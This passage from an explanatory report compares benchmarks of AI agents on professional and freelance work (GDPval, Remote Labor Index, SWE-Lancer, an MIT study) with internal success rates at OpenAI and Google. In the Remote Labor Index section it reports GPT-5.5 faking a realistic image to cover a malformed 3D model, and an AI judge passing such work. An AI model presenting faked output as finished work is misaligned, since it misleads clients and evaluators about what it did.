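where M is the model's working time, R the time to check its work, w its win rate and H the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took only about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, which gives an expected time of about 360 minutes. A model that worked 90 times as fast as the experts would thus have saved them 11% of their time. With a win rate below about 28%, trying the model would have cost more time than it saved.

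### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from work that freelancers had already done. They began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, removed those that didn't suit a benchmark, such as physical work, and paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of past projects. The final set has 240 projects from 23 categories, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Freelancers reported a median time of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

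An AI succeeds on a project if its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because almost every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers audited every success, though, so the successes are probably genuine.

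The best agent at launch, in October 2025, was a commercial product called Manus, which completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. In the July 2026 update, the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives its success rate as 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the top figure at 16.1%.)

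Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before they submit it. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models, because both used the newer set-up. But Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, to allow for Fable 5's higher prices.

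When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken people, AI success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. It therefore decided against using time horizons for this benchmark and kept reporting success rates. Models still cannot do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they can finish other work that takes a person hours, such as some digital art, in minutes.

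Even the best model had only about 38 successes, too few to rule out a gentle decline in success rate as projects get longer. A decline as steep as the one on METR's suite would have been hard to miss, because a model that completed 16% of 12-hour projects would then complete about 38% of three-hour projects and 5% of 48-hour ones.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It calibrated this judge on earlier models, for which human evaluators had found a success rate of 3.3%. The judge passed far too much of the newer models' work, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom. An evaluator could notice this only by opening the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. The judge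 still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them, but its success rates would have exaggerated recent progress.

### SWE-Lancer: paid software jobs

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer also comes from Upwork but contains only software work. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, reports that SWE-Lancer has more than 1,400 jobs, which had paid over $1 million in total. In the coding jobs, worth up to $32,000 each, a model has to fix a bug or build a feature. The finished program then has to pass end-to-end tests that engineers have checked three times. In the management jobs, the model reads several technical proposals and succeeds if it picks the one the original manager picked.

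When SWE-Lancer launched in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, which would have earned it about $403,000. The management score probably includes some lucky guesses, since the model only had to choose from a list.

SWE-Lancer records the price of each job, not the hours it took. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict a model's success, a result that puzzled METR. One possible explanation is that long software jobs are no harder for models than short ones, which would contradict METR's results on similar work. Another is that price is a poor measure of hours, because it also depends on who does the work and how urgently the client needs it. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Brand and Burnham found that freelancers' hours matched their pay fairly well. Timing engineers on a sample of SWE-Lancer jobs would show which explanation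 is right.

### Thousands of tasks, rated by workers

The broadest sample is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, April 2026, revised July), which drew on nearly the whole range of US occupations in O*NET. It kept only tasks that involve text and on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This excluded purely physical work. The sample had 6,648 tasks, with one or two concrete examples of each, and five of 41 models answered each example.

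People with experience of the work then estimated how long the task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Most of the tasks take people between one and ten hours.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored 7 or more. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if that pace continues, but they consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

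A tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate on an average task by only 6.6 percentage points. The paper's title refers to what this means for workers. If success falls steeply with length, models go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them, which is the "crashing wave". In the "rising tide", success barely falls with length, so models get better at short and long tasks together as they improve.

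A tenfold increase in task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.3. Mertens and colleagues found a factor of about 2.9 in METR's data. (METR's own average slope, from curves for individual models, is steeper still.) They considered several explanations for the difference.

The shortest tasks explain little of the gap between METR's slope and the flatter one that Mertens and colleagues found. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which models almost always pass, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope barely changed. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten their own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, while theirs are open-ended and cover many more fields.

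The choice of fields can't be the main reason, because the curve was almost as flat for computer and mathematical occupations alone. The format of the test may matter more. Every task came with all the information it required, and the model replied once, in at most 700 words, without opening a file or running a program. A job may take a person two days because they have to gather information and work through many files, and the remaining work may be much shorter once someone has put everything into a prompt. Most answers were well below the word limit, so the researchers think it rarely limited the models. It could equally mean that few of the long tasks still required much work in this form.

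Rating errors could also flatten the curve. Suppose models actually succeed on 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, but raters misjudge one answer in five. The measured rates would be 74% and 38%, shrinking the gap from 60 percentage points to 36. Mertens and colleagues don't expect such errors to change their estimates much.

The relationship also varied by kind of work and was clearest in personal care, engineering, computing and management. In about half of the job groups, it was indistinguishable from zero, though some of those samples were small. Legal work had only 600 ratings, which are compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a moderate rise.

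### What happens to a horizon when the curve is nearly flat

A nearly flat curve still gives a time horizon, but small changes in the success rate then change that horizon enormously. Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve for each quality standard, and the last column shows the task length at which each curve reaches 50% success.

| Standard the answer has to meet | Answers that meet it | 50% time horizon |
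|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60% | About 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

For the same answers from the same models, raising the standard from usable to average lowers the success rate by only ten percentage points but makes the horizon nearly 40 times shorter. The last figure is far outside the range of the data and is not evidence about the models. The choice of success rate has an even larger effect. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon on METR's suite, but less than 1/100,000 of it on the curve for usable answers.

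Doubling times have the same problem. If a tenfold increase in length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by b, and progress raises it by δ each year, the horizon doubles every

D = 0.301 b / δ

years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A flatter curve has a smaller b and therefore a shorter doubling time, even if the models improve no faster. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's recent trend. With their slope of 0.27, this implies that δ is about 0.36, or eight to nine percentage points a year near a 60% success rate. If b were 1.08, their estimate for METR's data, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

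The 2.7-month figure therefore doesn't show that AI is improving faster at office work than at programming. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to report how success rates change over time. Their data suggest that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which sounds much slower but describes the same progress.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that task length only weakly predicts success on METR's suite, but only for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Here length is a weak predictor across almost the whole range. Tasks can still differ consistently in difficulty for reasons other than length, so a measure of ability based on which tasks a model passes could work where a time horizon doesn't.

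### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts in 71% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, it completed 2.5% of the projects.

The difference in length explains only a small part of this. GDPval's public tasks take a median of five hours and the freelance projects 11.5. Even if success fell as steeply with length as on METR's suite, that difference would lower a 71% success rate only to about 55%. Another benchmark of professional work, APEX-Agents, also counts against length as the main cause. Its tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take people about two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. (Its makers did revise the tasks to make them harder for models.)

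Missing context can make a model perform much worse. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. It struggled in particular to work out the missing context. APEX-Agents makes the relevant context harder to find by mixing the documents a task needs with files from unrelated projects. But GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply everything the task requires, so missing context explains little of the gap between them.

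The kind of output probably explains much more. GDPval tasks mostly end in text or ordinary office files. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of 3D models, video, audio and design, partly because its evaluators needed to see or hear the results in a web browser. Models are generally weaker with images and sound than with text, as METR's computer-use results also suggest. At launch, evaluators found that 46% of the AI work was of poor quality, 36% had missing parts and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes. The tools made this worse. Agents on Linux couldn't use Photoshop, and some had to rely on a separate video generator, whose weaknesses carried over into their work.

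The two benchmarks also define success differently, although both compare the AI's work with a professional's. GDPval ranks the two pieces of work, so a model can win with something no client would want if the human's work is poor, or lose with something usable. The Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept. The worker ratings are a rough guide to how much the standard can matter. The share of successful answers fell from 60% under the loosest standard to 27% under the strictest, a fourfold change in the odds of success. The odds for GPT-5.2 differ by a factor of nearly 100 between the two benchmarks, so the standard alone is unlikely to account for the gap.

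Nobody has varied these features one at a time on the same tasks, so exactly how much each contributes is unknown. The most informative experiment would give evaluators from both benchmarks the same work, and test models on long projects that produce text and short ones that produce video.

### What paid task sets leave out

In all four sets, each task is a single request with a fixed goal rather than part of a working relationship. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams, as well as work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

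The tasks also leave out the background knowledge an employee has, such as the company's policies, why an earlier attempt failed and which colleague to ask. Brand and Burnham point out that this matters less for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often start without such knowledge. Its projects therefore represent freelance work better than GDPval's tasks represent office jobs. Brand and Burnham expect even AI systems with very high scores on these benchmarks to lead people to delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, but not to replace whole jobs.

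A success rate also doesn't show how serious a failure is. On GDPval, a slightly weaker report and a dangerous piece of advice both count as one loss. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, which included insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If the model lost about 60% of the time, roughly one task in 55 would be a catastrophic failure, or four or five a year for someone who gave it one task every working day.

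These omissions matter most for the longest work. GDPval's longest task would take an expert 605 hours, about 15 weeks of full-time work. The model still gets it as one request with all the information at the start, and the client can't change the requirements partway through.

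## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

People who use AI agents at work choose which tasks to hand over, sometimes explain them badly, and can step in when the work goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents completed tasks their staff gave them. The agents could do some tasks that take a person hours, but they reached 80% success only on those that take a few minutes.

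OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026, with results from January to July. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, extended the results to October and appeared on 18 November.

### How OpenAI identified tasks and successes

OpenAI examined how the members of its research organisation, including scientists and people who build infrastructure or manage projects, used coding agents. For the September post, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories, to judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed for them.

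OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes it couldn't determine. If these were a third of all tasks and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Agents probably do worse on work that is hard to check, so the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low. OpenAI also dropped any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which removed the noisiest results.

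In the September data, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The main figures in the November post are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

This difference also affects how to read OpenAI's claim that it now has an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail most day-long tasks when nobody helps it.

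### The results

| Human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, and the rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled. In October, agents still failed more than half the tasks in each group.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post.

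| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

Monitoring may suit agents because it takes a person a long time but requires few decisions. If nothing goes wrong during a training run, an agent might succeed just by reporting that. Code for serving models has to work with a large existing system, and one mistake can break it. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

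These differences are large enough to make a single time horizon misleading even within one company. If monitoring and inference tasks were equally long, the gap between success rates of 79% and 25% would imply a 17-fold difference in time horizon, based on METR's average slope.

Agents can be valuable without finishing tasks alone. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Researchers still complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close checking. The surveys cover a small group of employees of the company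 that makes the agents, but they show why unaided success is a poor measure of how much agents speed up research.

### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google released comparable data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, announced on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the release includes a chart of success by task length much like OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it doesn't show the rate of improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research from end to end.

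Naam compares both companies' results with METR's trend in time horizons at 80% success. METR had not measured the newest models, so he estimated their time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting about five points as one doubling of the time horizon.

| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Extrapolated benchmark horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 |
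| OpenAI | About 16 minutes, after adjustment | About 9 hours | 33 |

The hours in the third column follow from Naam's ratios. He finds an even larger gap, more than a hundredfold, for the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. Naam says Anthropic has not released equally detailed data, so the comparison covers only two companies.

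### What could produce the gap

The nine-hour horizon is an extrapolation, since the longest 80% horizon on Naam's METR chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching nine hours takes a little more than one doubling, or about six points on Epoch's index. If the models at OpenAI and Google were no better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the ratio would fall from 33 to 15 at OpenAI and from 41 to about 27 at Google. The extrapolation therefore explains part of the gap, but most of the gap remains when the comparison uses METR's own estimate. That estimate is also uncertain, because 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve.

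**Unclear requests and broken tools.** METR tries to make sure that every task in its suite is possible. A researcher might ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent might fail because another program it depends on has stopped working. If a share u of the requests is impossible for reasons like these, and the agent succeeds on a share p of the others, its observed success rate is

q = (1 − u)p

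When u is 10%, an agent that completes 80% of the possible tasks has an observed success rate of 72%. With METR's average slope, the observed rate falls to 72% on tasks about 1.7 times as long as those where it is 80%, so correcting for the impossible requests would lengthen the 80% horizon by about 70%. If u were 20%, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of requests, so no imperfect agent would have an 80% horizon.

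Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for these problems to get 16 minutes. He made no such adjustment to Google's nine minutes, so the two companies may be closer than they appear in the table. He reports that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

**Whose time the estimates describe.** The September post describes OpenAI's estimate only as the time "a human" would take, which leaves open how much background that person has. Outsiders can need several times as long as insiders, as METR's contractors did. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's systems, a 16-minute task might take METR's baseliners well over an hour. Naam accepts that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten, but considers it insufficient because the gaps are larger. It could still be the largest single cause.

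Stricter standards may explain part of the gap, because researchers need code their team can use, while a benchmark may only require code that passes a test. METR's study of code review showed that the stricter standard can shorten time horizons severalfold. TechRadar likewise reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. How much of the gap this explains depends on whether the classifier detected those mistakes. Requiring an agent to work unaided can also lower its score, because a researcher may step in early when the agent would have succeeded alone.

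METR's tasks are self-contained, while changes to a company's research software have to fit a system that many other people are also changing. The breakdown by kind of work shows that differences in the work could greatly affect the measured horizon. With identical agents, a company whose staff mostly delegated monitoring would measure a much longer horizon than one whose staff mostly delegated inference code.

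These factors multiply, so none has to be very large. A factor of 5 for insiders' times, 3 for stricter standards and 2.2 for the extrapolation would produce the whole 33-fold gap at OpenAI. This is only one possible split, and some of the causes overlap. For instance, an insider may write a short, unclear request because another insider would understand it.

The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to have both insiders and outsiders do a sample of delegated tasks, then rerun the agents on those tasks with complete instructions and working tools. Both an automatic test and the researcher who requested the task could grade the results. Until someone does this, the gap is good evidence that benchmark hours overstate what agents do reliably in these companies, but weak evidence about the cause.

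### People choose what to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks unless it changes the suite, but researchers at OpenAI give agents different tasks as their view of what agents can do changes. OpenAI warns that part of the increase since March may come from such changes. It had already reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, along with much more monitoring and technical help.

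An agent's overall success rate can hide progress if researchers give better agents harder tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks researchers give it are easy. Its overall success rate is 50%. A better agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but researchers trust it with harder work, so only 40% of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is also 50%.

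Grouping the tasks by human time doesn't solve the problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Someone who used to hand over only routine three-hour jobs may start handing over three-hour jobs that depend on a difficult design decision.

Selection can also make agents appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of the work, overall success rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. Researchers have good reason to shift their requests like this as they learn what agents do well.

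The growth in use makes both effects more likely. Infobae reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Someone running several agents can risk trying tasks that will probably fail, which lowers the success rate. They also have less time to watch each agent, so they may intervene less. Some tasks that would once have succeeded with help would then count as unaided successes.

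OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by reporting the success rate for each kind of work every month and averaging the rates with fixed weights, such as each kind's share in March. Rerunning the same set of old requests on each new model would be better, because it would also hold difficulty constant within each kind of work. Both methods would gradually become less representative of current work, so OpenAI would also need to publish how the mix of work changes.

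Without such a correction, the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure how much the agents themselves improved, but they do now finish more of the work researchers give them in that range of lengths. That may be more useful to know for someone interested in the effect on OpenAI's research.

### How fast the real horizon is growing

Naam's strongest claim is that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If he is right, subtracting a fixed number of months from a forecast won't correct it.

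The published success rates allow a rough check. The results in the table below come from assigning the two groups of tasks typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

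The same data therefore show fairly fast growth at 50% success and very slow growth at 80%. The curve flattened between March and October because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. The October figure matches Naam's adjusted one partly by luck, since this calculation doesn't adjust for impossible requests.

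Impossible requests and broken tools could explain some of the slow growth at 80%, because a better model cannot fix them. If they affect a constant share of requests, they limit success near the top of the curve much more than near 50%. But slow growth at 80% could also mean that agents are learning to do long tasks occasionally without becoming dependable on short ones, which would seriously limit their usefulness to employers. The data so far are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

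On METR's second suite, horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. If benchmark horizons keep growing at that rate and horizons on real work double every 5 months, the gap between them doubles about every 13 months. If real-work horizons at 80% success double every 19 months, as estimated, the gap doubles every four to five months. Naam's conclusion is therefore much stronger for work that must be reliable than for work where a 50% chance of success is enough.

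People who rely on METR's trend usually reply that its growth rate matters more than its level. Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that could do many software tasks that now take people days or weeks. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the real horizon would be about 18 months behind the benchmark horizon if the gap stayed constant.

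A critic called Mouthy Infidel, quoted in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, argues that METR's horizons, Epoch's index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth and that extending these trends "suggests very short timelines." OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch's own version since late 2024. At five points per doubling, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. However, the two versions use different tests, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version.

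This agreement is good evidence that progress on benchmarks has not slowed. It does little to answer Naam's argument that tasks with clear, checkable results have become less representative of real work, because all three measures rely mainly on such tasks. The better reply uses OpenAI's own data. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 31 months, around May 2029. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for software tasks was mid-2029. At 80% success, the same extrapolation gives a date after 2040. Both extrapolations rest on results from just two months and on a changing set of tasks, so they are much too uncertain to use as forecasts.
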